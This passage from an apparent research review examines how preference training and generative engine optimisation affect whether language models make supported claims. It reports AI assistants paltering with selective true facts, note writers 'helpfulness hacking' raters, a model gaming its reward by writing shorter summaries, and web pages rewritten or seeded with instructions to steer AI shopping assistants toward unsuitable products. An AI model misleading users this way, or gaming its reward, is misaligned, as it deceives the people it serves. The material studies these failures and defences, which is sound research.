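Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value of customers' eventual choices. Before training, paltering and unverified claims did similar damage, with coefficients of −0.49 and −0.58. After training, paltering was clearly worse, at −0.89 compared with −0.53 for unverified claims. An assistant that stopped making unsupported claims could therefore still do considerable harm by choosing which true facts to mention.

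Human validation of the judge is stronger for unverified claims than for paltering. Ten people assessed each of 30 scenarios for each kind of language, and they agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The judge matched their majority view on 90% of scenarios for unverified claims (kappa 0.80) but only 70% for paltering (kappa 0.39). In a second study, people who first read the judge's reasoning agreed with it about 90% of the time, though the reasoning may have swayed them.

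### Community Notes: approval from people who disagree

Both experiments used audiences that could not check the sources. Readers of Community Notes can. On X, volunteers add short notes with links to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. To find such notes, its algorithm models the rating that user u gives to note n as

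r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and fᵤ · fₙ is how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. A note that appeals to only one political side gets most of its good ratings through fᵤ · fₙ, so its score stays low.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people, while people continue to rate them. Three of the paper's nine authors worked for Community Notes. Li, De and colleagues also proposed training the AI writers on the ratings, which they called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft, and a program would use those predictions to calculate the draft's expected helpfulness score, which would serve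 as the reward.

In their proposal, Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness ratings don't perfectly track accuracy, a model trained on them could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking", and add that a capable model might assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving raters AI tools that check a note's sources or argue for and against it. They also warn that notes could become bland and uniform, that human writers could be discouraged, and that there could be more notes than people can rate.

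Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects against partisan notes, but not against mistakes that everyone makes. If raters on the left and the right both judge a note by its tone and the names of its sources without opening the links, their agreement is weak evidence that the sources support the note.

### How AI notes fared with raters

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The writer followed prompts and was not trained on ratings, so the study shows what raters prefer but doesn't test how optimising for those preferences would change the notes.

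Raters across the political spectrum found the AI notes more helpful than the human notes. The average share of "helpful" ratings was 79.6% for AI notes and 68.1% for human notes among left-leaning raters, 89.6% and 76.8% among neutral ones, and 73.1% and 67.5% among right-leaning ones. A smaller share of AI notes reached the threshold for public display (13.1%, compared with 18.0%), but the AI writer could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, nearly equal shares of AI and human notes reached the threshold.

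Raters can also attach tags that explain their ratings. The table compares AI and human notes on the same posts. Raters could choose the tag "good sources" with a favourable or middling rating, and the other tags with an unfavourable or middling one.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Irrelevant sources | 15.9% | 15.9% |
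| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% (difference not significant) |

The AI notes did better on the tags about source quality, but not on the tags closest to support and accuracy. Li and Bakker also found that the AI notes cited websites with better reputations for factual reporting. The writer checked that links worked before posting, but a page can have a working link and be on a reputable website without supporting the note.

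### A writer trained on community ratings

X has since put a version of the training proposal into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own Community Writer, which wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed to everyone. All six authors work on Community Notes. Community Writer uses an ordinary version of Grok and one with further training on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful.

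The system also selects for helpfulness after training. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a small classifier trained on past ratings picks the best. Another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. Once a note is posted, the system monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three. If raters find persuasive but poorly supported notes helpful, training and each later step could favour those notes.

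One filter does look at the sources of notes on posts with images or video. A model compares screenshots of the post and the linked pages, for example to check that a photograph comes from the earlier event that the note names. This could catch some unsupported notes, but Miller and colleagues evaluate the system mainly by approval, speed, views and the number of ratings it uses. Neither their main results nor those of Li and Bakker include the share of notes that the linked pages support. The closest figure in either paper is from Allen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That figure measures factual accuracy rather than support from the linked pages, and it predates the AI writers.

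The data for a better test may already exist. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit notes from both the specially trained Grok and the ordinary one. Researchers could check how often the pages linked in these pairs support each model's notes. The comparison would not isolate the effect of training, because the two models have different prompts and their notes have already passed the filters. But it would measure support directly in a system people use.

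## What happens when web pages are rewritten so that an answer engine selects them?

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of rewriting a web page so that answer engines cite it more often or more prominently. Like the simulated customers in El and Zou's sales experiment, the engine selects pages without access to the original text. Checking its answer against the rewritten page cannot show whether the rewrite was faithful. Researchers have to compare the rewrite with the original page or the facts behind it, which many GEO studies do weakly or not at all.

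### Visibility and the "up to 40%" claim

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named the practice in a 2024 paper, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes their method. For each of 10,000 queries, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and had it write five answers with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages using one of nine strategies, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language, and compared the new answers with the old ones.

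They measured visibility as a page's share of the cited text. In the position-adjusted version, early sentences count for more:

Vᵢ = Σ wₛnₛ over sentences citing page i / Σ wₛnₛ over all pages and the sentences citing them

Here nₛ is the number of words in sentence s, and wₛ is a weight that is smaller for later sentences. Suppose an answer has two 20-word sentences, the first citing page A and the second citing page B. By word count alone, each page has 50% of the visibility. With weights of 1 and 0.6, page A has 62.5% and page B has 37.5%. The shares always add up to 100%, so one page's share can rise only if another's falls.

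Adding quotations, the best strategy, raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%. This relative gain of about 41% is the main source of the paper's widely repeated claim that GEO can increase visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez gives several reasons to read the claim narrowly. The rewritten page was already among the five that the model received, so the experiment could not show that an engine would find it. Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure clicks or traffic, or test whether readers pay more attention to earlier citations. They also tested the engine at one point in time, and the technology has changed quickly.

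Another of Martinez's reasons, and the one that matters most for faithfulness, is that no strong constraint required the added statistics and references to be true. An invented quotation could therefore increase visibility as much as a real one. Invention may not have been necessary, though, since just making the text more fluent raised the share to 24.7%, close to the 25.2% reached by adding statistics.

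### AutoGEO and FeatGEO

Later systems learn what an engine favours instead of relying on fixed strategies. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, which extracts written rules from an engine's behaviour. For each query, it takes the two retrieved pages with the largest gap in visibility and has a language model explain the gap. Further prompts condense the explanations, merge them into general rules and discard unreliable rules. A large model then rewrites pages to follow the rules. One rule is to cover all of a topic's key aspects and sub-topics, which the model could do by reorganising the page or by adding claims that the original never made.

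AutoGEO raised a page's overall visibility score from 20.2 to 43.8 on research questions with Gemini as the engine. Wu, Zhong and colleagues also measured whether the engine's answers remained useful, and found that they covered slightly more of the key points in a reference answer (42.4%, up from 40.3%). The answers' precision, one of two faithfulness scores, rose from 96.1% to 97.0%. The researchers conclude that the gains do not reduce "factual accuracy or semantic fidelity".

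These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion because they measure the engine's answer, not the rewritten page. An answer that accurately repeats a false addition is faithful to its source, and a reference answer may not cover the point at all. The researchers' comparison with two manipulative methods, which place instructions to the model inside a page, illustrates the problem. One of them raised the visibility score to 30.7, yet precision was 96.4%, slightly higher than with the original pages. The usefulness scores also sometimes fell. With Claude as the engine, AutoGEO's rewrites lowered precision from 96.5% to 85.0%.

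Wu, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO as a cheaper version of AutoGEO, using three rewards: one for visibility, one for following the rules, and one for keeping the original page's key points without contradicting them. When they removed the last reward, visibility fell slightly, from 38.5 to 37.8, so preserving the content did not appear to reduce visibility. They reported only visibility for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the reward improved faithfulness. The reward also may not discourage the model from adding new claims that don't contradict the key points.

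*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents FeatGEO, a method that treats visibility and quality as separate objectives. FeatGEO describes a page by 13 settings, including how many statistics and quotations it contains and how authoritative its tone is. A language model writes a page for each combination of settings. A search algorithm then keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on both objectives, varies them and repeats the process. Another model judges quality from features such as fluency, usefulness and credibility.

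Using two objectives keeps the search from optimising for visibility alone, but neither objective measures faithfulness. A page can seem credible because it is full of precise figures, whether or not they are real. Liu and Xu define the page generator as taking a topic and the settings, not an existing text to edit. A high setting for statistics therefore prompts the generator to include figures but provides none.

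Liu and Xu's tests also suggest that visibility gains depend heavily on the experiment. With GPT-4o mini as the engine, unmodified pages had 13.3% visibility, while pages rewritten with the nine older strategies had 10.9% to 12.2%, and those rewritten with the better of two versions of AutoGEO had 12.1%. Liu and Xu report that FeatGEO increased visibility over the unmodified pages with all three engines they tried, while maintaining or improving quality.

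### AgentGEO and similarity scores

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an engine cites a page at all. Their system, AgentGEO, compares an uncited page with a cited competitor, identifies a likely reason for the failure and edits the relevant part of the page. It then queries the engine again and tries another repair if the page is still uncited. The researchers tested the edited pages on new queries, so a page could not succeed merely by matching the wording of the queries used to edit it.

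AgentGEO's three "faithfulness" scores measure how similar the rewrite is to the original, whereas the usefulness scores for AutoGEO don't compare the two directly. TF-IDF similarity compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. Jaccard similarity, in its basic form, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows results for one of the two citation methods that Tian and colleagues tested.

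| Version of the page | Citation rate | TF-IDF | Embedding | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | – | – | – |
| Easier language | 71.1% | 82.2 | 86.7 | 30.3 |
| Added statistics | 60.5% | 95.5 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
| Added quotations | 59.0% | 96.8 | 93.9 | 74.9 |
| AutoGEO | 68.8% | 67.5 | 77.0 | 18.0 |
| AgentGEO | 79.5% | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.4 |

On all three measures, inserting statistics scores as more faithful than explaining the same content in easier language. The scores mainly reflect how much of the text stays the same, which can differ greatly from how well the original supports the rewrite. For example, an invented product page originally includes the sentence "The headphones run for 12 hours on a full charge."

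| Rewritten sentence | Jaccard similarity to the original | Supported by the original? |
|---|---|---|
| The headphones run for 21 hours on a full charge. | 9/11 = 82% | No |
| Battery life is 12 hours. | 2/13 = 15% | Yes |

The false sentence's similarity score is more than five times that of the true one. If a whole page has 500 distinct words and only that number changes, its Jaccard similarity to the original is still 499/501, or 99.6%. An entailment checker can make mistakes, but it is designed to reject the 21-hour claim.

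Tian and colleagues define the task as maximising citations while keeping similarity above a threshold, but they do not enforce a threshold when they combine edits. They rely on AgentGEO changing only small parts of a page, about 5% of the content on average. This limits how many claims can go wrong, but even a very small edit can introduce a wrong number. In one case, AgentGEO added detailed descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page about a machine learning course, but the engine still cited the online course provider Coursera. A high similarity score could not establish that the course had those prerequisites.

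Visibility scores are also hard to compare because methods differ in what they may change. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method can score higher on a benchmark because it has more freedom to edit, even if it is no better at optimising. The paper calls for every benchmark to specify what a method may change and what it must preserve. Without such a rule, a method that invents evidence can be judged by the same standard as one that only reorganises a page.

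### Truthful and distorted rewrites of the same page

Comparing truthful and untruthful rewrites of the same page is the clearest way to find out how much visibility depends on distortion. An overlapping team, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), made this comparison in *SafeGEO*, using AI shopping assistants that recommend products from retrieved pages. They wrote 600 requests for six kinds of product, such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each request, they chose three products that failed a requirement or suited the customer less well than the best answer.

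GPT-5.5 then rewrote the seller's page for one product at a time. The truthful and distorted versions had the same ten-line format and were about the same length. The truthful version kept the caveat that mattered to the customer's decision. The product's real features and the competing pages stayed the same, so only the seller's text could explain a change in the recommendation. The table shows how often the assistant placed the product in its top three.

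| Version of the seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Truthful rewrite | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Rewrite that hides a caveat | 80.8% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| Rewrite that claims an unmet requirement | 75.4% | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Average of eight distorted rewrites | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |

Truthful rewriting gained 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points over the original, and distorted rewriting gained another 70 to 78 points on average. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was only slightly more resistant. It placed the product in its top three 4.6% of the time after a truthful rewrite and 72.6% of the time after a distorted one.

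In these tests, the researchers deliberately chose products that the assistant should not have recommended, and a truthful page gave it the reason not to. Honest optimisation may still work when a page does answer the query, and clearer writing may be enough. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, simpler language raised the citation rate by 14.5 points, while added statistics raised it by 3.9.

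It is also unclear how much of the gain came from false or missing information, because all eight distorted rewrites in the average also made the product more prominent in the text. One of them combined this prominence with praise that had little to do with the request. It was not designed to hide a caveat or make a false claim about a requirement, yet it put the product in Gemma's top three 79.3% of the time.

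Gemma's citations suggest that the rewrites worked by getting it to rely on misleading lines. Across 22 kinds of distorted rewrite, Gemma tended to recommend the product more often when it cited the misleading lines more often (r = 0.91). When the evidence in its answer shifted towards misleading lines, Gemma overlooked the product's flaw 54.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% otherwise. Such an answer could score well for citation support while giving bad advice.

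Asking the assistant to justify its recommendations with citations was an unreliable defence. It reduced the product's top-three rate to 64.6% for Gemma, but increased it to 85.8% for Qwen and 93.2% for Devstral. The most effective defence was to have the assistant list supporting and conflicting evidence before it ranked the products. This reduced the rate to 49.9% for Gemma, 39.1% for Qwen and 73.2% for Devstral, still far above the rates for truthful pages.

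In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) used a similar design for general questions on subjects from medicine to entertainment. For each of 247 questions, they rewrote one of five source pages in two ways. The information-preserving version improved the structure and wording but kept every fact. The information-distorting version applied the same kind of optimisation and added a specific false claim. Three open models then wrote answers from the retrieved passages.

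A model judge scored each answer 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. Answers based on the distorted pages averaged 55.7%, and 79.1% of them were at least partly affected. Rewrites that preserved the information changed each model's accuracy by 1.5 points or less.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the answers cited either version, so there is no selection gain to compare with SafeGEO's. The 55.7% measures how far a false claim gets into an answer once its page is among the sources. It does not show that distortion made the page more visible.

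One of the existing defences they tested had the model check its answer against the retrieved passages and withhold the answer if the passages did not support it. With Qwen, this defence blocked 3.2% of answers when one page was distorted and 4.9% when all the pages were original. With Gemma, the rates were 6.8% and 6.4%. With the third model, Llama 4 Scout, it blocked nearly everything. One would expect a low blocking rate when a page is distorted, since that page supports the false claim.

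Usefulness scores would not have been a reliable warning either. Answers that fully adopted the false claim averaged 4.29 out of 5 for relevance, completeness and clarity, compared with 4.70 for answers that avoided it.

### LIVE-GEO's check on numbers

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, compared rewrites directly with the facts they were supposed to describe. Their benchmark, LIVE-GEO, has a public website with products from 80 fictional brands. Each brand has six products with the same specifications and almost the same price, one with its original text and five with text rewritten by different GEO methods. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the URLs of the product pages and asked each to rank the six products.

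Before publication, a model checks every number in a rewritten description against the specifications. It flags numbers that contradict the specifications or have no basis in them, but accepts unit conversions and values that follow from the specifications. This check would catch the change from 12 to 21 hours. The model's judgements matched the correct labels in 90.7% of 194 test cases, and agreed with the majority of human reviewers on all 50 descriptions they examined.

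When the number check flags a description, Kong and colleagues still publish it unchanged and record the flag in a separate file. Other checks reject malformed files, changes to fields that users may not edit, and malicious content. The number check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from the strategy of adding statistics, one of the nine that Aggarwal and colleagues had tested. That strategy involves adding figures, and a product with only six specified attributes has few real ones.

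The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises its text in response to the rankings it receives. Its product came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, at least 56 percentage points ahead of the next version on each engine. Unsupported figures do not explain this success. Only six flags went to methods other than added statistics, so at least 74 of CORE's 80 descriptions passed the number check. CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because Kong and colleagues had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its text. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, ranked CORE's product last on average and most often put the original first.

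Passing the check gives only limited assurance that a rewrite is faithful. The GEO methods also rewrote seven customer reviews for each product, which the check does not cover. On a real shopping site, such a rewrite could misrepresent what a customer said even if every number were correct. The check also excludes claims without numbers, so a description could say that a product has a feature it lacks, or omit an important caveat, without being flagged. LIVE-GEO lets users penalise flagged products by moving them below the others. This would push down the pages with added statistics but leave most of CORE's pages in place, regardless of their other claims.

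## Does rewarding support restore faithfulness, and what does it cost in preference?

LIVE-GEO's optional penalty acts on finished pages. A developer can instead penalise unsupported claims during training, so that the model writes fewer of them. How much this lowers preference depends on how the support term enters the objective and on which drafts the model can write.

### Four ways to add support to the objective

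A weighted penalty replaces the preference score r with

r − μ(1 − s)

where s is the share of an answer's sentences that its sources support and μ sets the size of the penalty. With μ = 4, an answer loses 2 points if half of its sentences are unsupported. The KL penalty stays as before, so the best solution still reweights the starting model's drafts, now in proportion to exp(λ(r − μ(1 − s))).

The table uses the earlier model with four equally likely drafts, in which the more popular drafts are less supported. The last two columns give each draft's probability after optimisation at λ = 1.

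| Draft | Preference score r | Support s | Score with penalty (μ = 4) | Probability without penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.2% | 11.3% |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| D | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 64.4% | 30.7% |

The penalty raises average support from 0.62 to 0.75, most of the way back to the starting model's 0.80. It lowers the average preference score from 2.49 to 1.88, compared with 1.50 for the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the penalised model would win 57% of comparisons with the starting model, down from 68% without the penalty.

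Another approach is to require a minimum level of support. Applying the minimum to the average over all answers is equivalent to the weighted penalty, because some value of μ gives the same solution. In the example, requiring an average of 0.75 gives a μ of about 4. Applying the minimum to each answer works as a gate, so an answer receives its preference score only if its own support is high enough. With a gate at 0.75, draft D gets 0 instead of 3, average support is 0.81 and the average preference score is 1.69. But the gate gives no extra reward for A's perfect support over C's 0.8, and an answer that just misses the minimum gets no more than a complete fabrication. If every answer that GRPO samples for a prompt fails the gate, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

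DPO learns from pairs of answers, so a developer can reward support by relabelling the pairs. The obvious rule is to swap the chosen and rejected answers whenever the chosen one is less supported. In the example, this swaps all six pairs, and the model learns to rank the drafts purely by support. A less drastic rule counts a draft as acceptable only if its support is at least 0.75. Only the three pairs that contain D then need swapping, and the preferred order becomes C, B, A, D.

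The developer can also train for preference first and for support in a separate later stage, with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the preference-trained version. In theory, this gives the same result as the weighted penalty if κ = λμ, where κ is the strength of the second stage, because the first stage multiplies each draft's probability by exp(λr) and the second by exp(κs). In practice, the second stage can learn only from drafts that the model samples, and the first stage has already cut the probability of A, the fully supported draft, from 25% to 3.2%.

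### The frontier between preference and support

Varying μ traces a frontier between the two averages. These are the results for the four drafts at λ = 1.

| μ | Average preference score | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

Any other set of probabilities that improves on a row in one column must do worse in the other or have a larger KL divergence from the starting model. At μ = 6, the model is slightly better than the starting model on both measures. Support can therefore be fully restored while keeping some of the gain in preference, but only about 0.06 of the original 0.99 points.

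The loss in preference is large because the model has no draft that is both popular and well supported. Suppose it could also write a fifth draft, as popular as D and fully supported, and initially wrote all five equally often. Without a penalty, the average preference score would be 2.69 and average support 0.77. With μ = 4, they would be 2.66 and 0.92. The penalty would lower preference by 0.04 points instead of 0.62, and would raise support slightly more than before.

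Better drafts can come from a more capable model, more relevant sources or earlier training on good examples. An experiment may therefore find that rewarding support reduces preference sharply because the model it tested could be interesting only by embellishing, or only slightly because supported answers were easy to find in the task.

### Informativeness and length in summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a support reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They took an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned to summarise BBC articles from examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward combined a KL penalty with the log-probability that the entailment classifier from *TRUE* assigned to "entailed". It included no preference score, so only the KL penalty kept the summaries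 useful.

The model learned to make unsupported claims from its training examples. In this dataset, the summary is an article's opening sentence and the source is the rest of the article, so the summary often contains facts that are missing from the source. Human raters judged only 23.6% of these reference summaries to be supported by the source.

Roit and colleagues trained one version with a light KL penalty and another with a heavier one. They also sampled the second version at a lower temperature, which made its output less varied. The human ratings below cover 100 articles, and three people rated each summary.

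| Measure | Before | Heavier KL penalty | Light KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the classifier used as the reward | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Score from a different checker, based on questions and answers | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
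| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The reward clearly improved support, since human ratings and scores from a checker not used in training both rose. Its effect on informativeness is harder to judge. ROUGE fell, but it measures overlap with reference summaries that are mostly unsupported, so removing unsupported claims could by itself lower the score.

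The lost details are more direct evidence of a drawback. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with the heavier penalty, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the new version left out a detail, and in 13 it replaced a specific detail with a broader description. One summary originally said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The later version mentioned the arrests but not the suspected crime.

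Raters nevertheless found the new summaries more salient, so the missing details may not have mattered much to them. That may not hold for longer texts, because a one-sentence summary has to leave out nearly everything, while readers of a long answer may want the dates, places and causes that are easiest to get wrong.

The loss also depended on model size. A version with 220 million parameters learned to raise its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references, while larger models changed the length only slightly under the same settings.

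Many errors remained because the classifier missed them. A majority of raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the model with the light penalty, and 28 of those errors were small additions such as a name or a number. One summary called a man an ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The description was true and the classifier had probably learned it in training, so it may have missed that the fact was absent from the article.

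In a comparison on Reddit posts, the classifier passed 94.1% of summaries from the model trained only on examples, 99.4% after training with the entailment reward, and 94.6% from another team's model trained on human preferences. The preference-trained model's summaries were longer, averaging 37 tokens against 28 for the examples-only model and 27 for the entailment-trained one, but their pass rate was no lower than the examples-only model's. The teams started from different models, and no readers chose between the summaries, so the comparison cannot show how the entailment reward affected readers' preferences.

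### Accuracy when the model finds its own evidence

More recently, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) combined a gate with a weighted reward in *MedAgent-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts, then write a cited summary of the evidence and answer an exam question. Before this training, the model had learned from about 38,000 worked examples, which they had filtered for correct answers and supported claims.

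They continued the training with GRPO in two ways. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. The other maximised

R = cg + 0.5f + 0.2v − 0.1q

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, v is the share of searches that returned relevant evidence, and q is the share of the search budget used. The gate g is 1 only if an entailment checker gives every claim a probability above 0.7 of support from its own citations. If it does, f is the average of those probabilities. If any claim fails, g is 0 and f is −0.5.

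Excluding its search terms, the reward for a correct answer is 1.45 if each claim scores 0.9, but −0.25 if just one claim lacks a citation. The reward for a wrong answer is 0.45 if each claim scores 0.9. A wrong answer with sound citations therefore scores higher than a correct one with a single uncited claim, so training on this reward could in principle reduce accuracy.

GPT-5.5 judged every result in the table except the share of correct answers. The ratings run from 0 to 5, and the composite averages correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and avoidance of overclaiming.

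| Measure | Starting model | Reward for correct answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims without a supporting citation | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Rating for correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Rating for factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Composite rating | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised the correctness rating by 0.60 and lowered the support rating by 0.43. The composite rating, an average of five dimensions, still rose because gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed losses in the other two. A developer who looked only at the composite would have missed the decline in support.

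One answer that earned the full reward despite a factual error shows how this can happen. The model trained only on correct answers was asked for the best initial drug treatment for a man with diabetes and heart disease. It retrieved one guideline and recommended the right drugs, but added, without a citation, that one of them had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

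The full reward more than reversed the increase in claims without a supporting citation, bringing their rate well below where it started, and accuracy did not fall. GPT-5.5 was not the checker used in training, so the improvement is unlikely to come just from exploiting that checker. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims from the two trained models and found a similarly large difference between the models.

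The full reward also included terms for searching well, so Chen and colleagues tested the support terms separately. Without the gate and the weighted support reward, 28.5% of claims lacked a supporting citation. Adding back the weighted reward alone reduced this to 12.8%, and adding the gate as well reduced it to 4.7%. Accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.1% in all three versions, so the support terms did not visibly reduce accuracy on these exams.

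Giving support more weight did seem to reduce accuracy slightly. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 increased the answers' overlap with the claims that physicians expected from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%. The researchers report that the model began to hedge. The one-point fall is not much larger than the variation between training runs (about 0.4 points), but it fits the frontier in the four-draft example, where more support beyond some point means less of something else.

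The full reward had a larger drawback when searches failed. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with passages for unrelated questions, accuracy fell to 69.4% for the model trained only on correct answers and to 58.5% for the model with the full reward. With no evidence at all, the figures were 67.8% and 54.6%. The support reward had made the model depend on its sources, as intended, but this also made it worse at guessing when the sources were useless.

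None of these figures measures preference. The closest is a rating of communication in open-ended medical consultations, also by GPT-5.5. The starting model scored 57.2 out of 100, compared with 55.1 after training on correct answers and 62.8 after training with the full reward. This suggests the support reward did not make answers less readable, but no person or model chose between the answers.

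### Accuracy when the sources are given

Training on correct answers does not always reduce support. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed set of documents, some of them irrelevant, and questions that required several facts. One question asked for the average income in the country of a television programme's creator. An untrained model wrongly concluded that the creator was English, but then used the American average and gave the correct figure, $59,039.

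The CRAFT method has the model write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. Four equally weighted rewards cover the format, the choice of documents, the answer and faithfulness. For the faithfulness reward, a model judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents, leads to the answer and makes only claims that the cited documents support.

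The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the judge's reward. "Faithful" here refers to the share of responses that passed the judge's overall assessment.

| Test set and measure | Before training | Trained without judge reward | Trained with judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue: correct | 35.8% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| MuSiQue: faithful | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA: correct | 56.5% | 62.5% | 64.1% |
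| HotpotQA: faithful | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct | 57.9% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: faithful | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

Most of the improvement in faithfulness came without the judge's reward. Rewarding the right choice of documents probably helped, but it can't fully explain the improvement, because faithfulness also rose in five of six comparisons for two simpler response formats that had no list of documents and no reward for choosing them.

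Different kinds of questions may explain the difference from MedAgent-R1. When the answer depends on combining facts from the supplied documents, following those documents helps the model get it right, so correctness and support tend to rise together. A medical model, however, can often answer an exam question from memory and add citations afterwards. In the terms of the four-draft example, the covariance between the reward and support would be positive for the document-based questions and negative for the exam questions.

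Adding the judge's reward raised accuracy by an average of 1.75 percentage points and faithfulness by 1.89. Both measures improved in all 12 comparisons at this model size, but the gains were small, and adding the reward made training take 23% longer.

The same judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, supplied both the reward and the final faithfulness scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. Two people assessed 500 of the trained model's responses and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. However, the judge passed 25 of the 108 responses that people failed on whether the documents supported the claims. With that many missed errors, a 1.89-point difference is weak evidence of better support. The accuracy gain is more reliable because it does not depend on the judge.

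Smaller models did not always improve in both accuracy and faithfulness. In one format without a list of documents, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 38.5% to 53.1% while its faithfulness score fell from 70.0% to 7.3%. In two other formats, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 84–92% for faithfulness but got no answers right.

Another drawback of CRAFT's full format is its length, which averaged 145 tokens, compared with 11 for a version that gave only the answer. The longer responses were more accurate on all three test sets, but the experiment did not measure whether people would want to read them.

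### Preference and relabelled pairs

An experiment has to reward preference rather than correctness to measure how much a penalty on unsupported claims reduces preference. An unsupported statistic can make a sales pitch more attractive even though it would not make an exam answer more correct, and the penalty would then remove something that readers liked.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, came closer by comparing a starting model, ordinary DPO and F-DPO, a version of DPO with relabelled pairs. They took preference pairs from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o mini label every answer as factual or not. To get enough examples of each kind, they also had a model plant errors in correct answers. If the chosen answer contained errors and the rejected one did not, F-DPO swapped the two labels, so that the factual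 answer became the chosen one.

F-DPO also gives more weight to pairs that differ in factuality. Its loss is

−log σ(β(m − kh))

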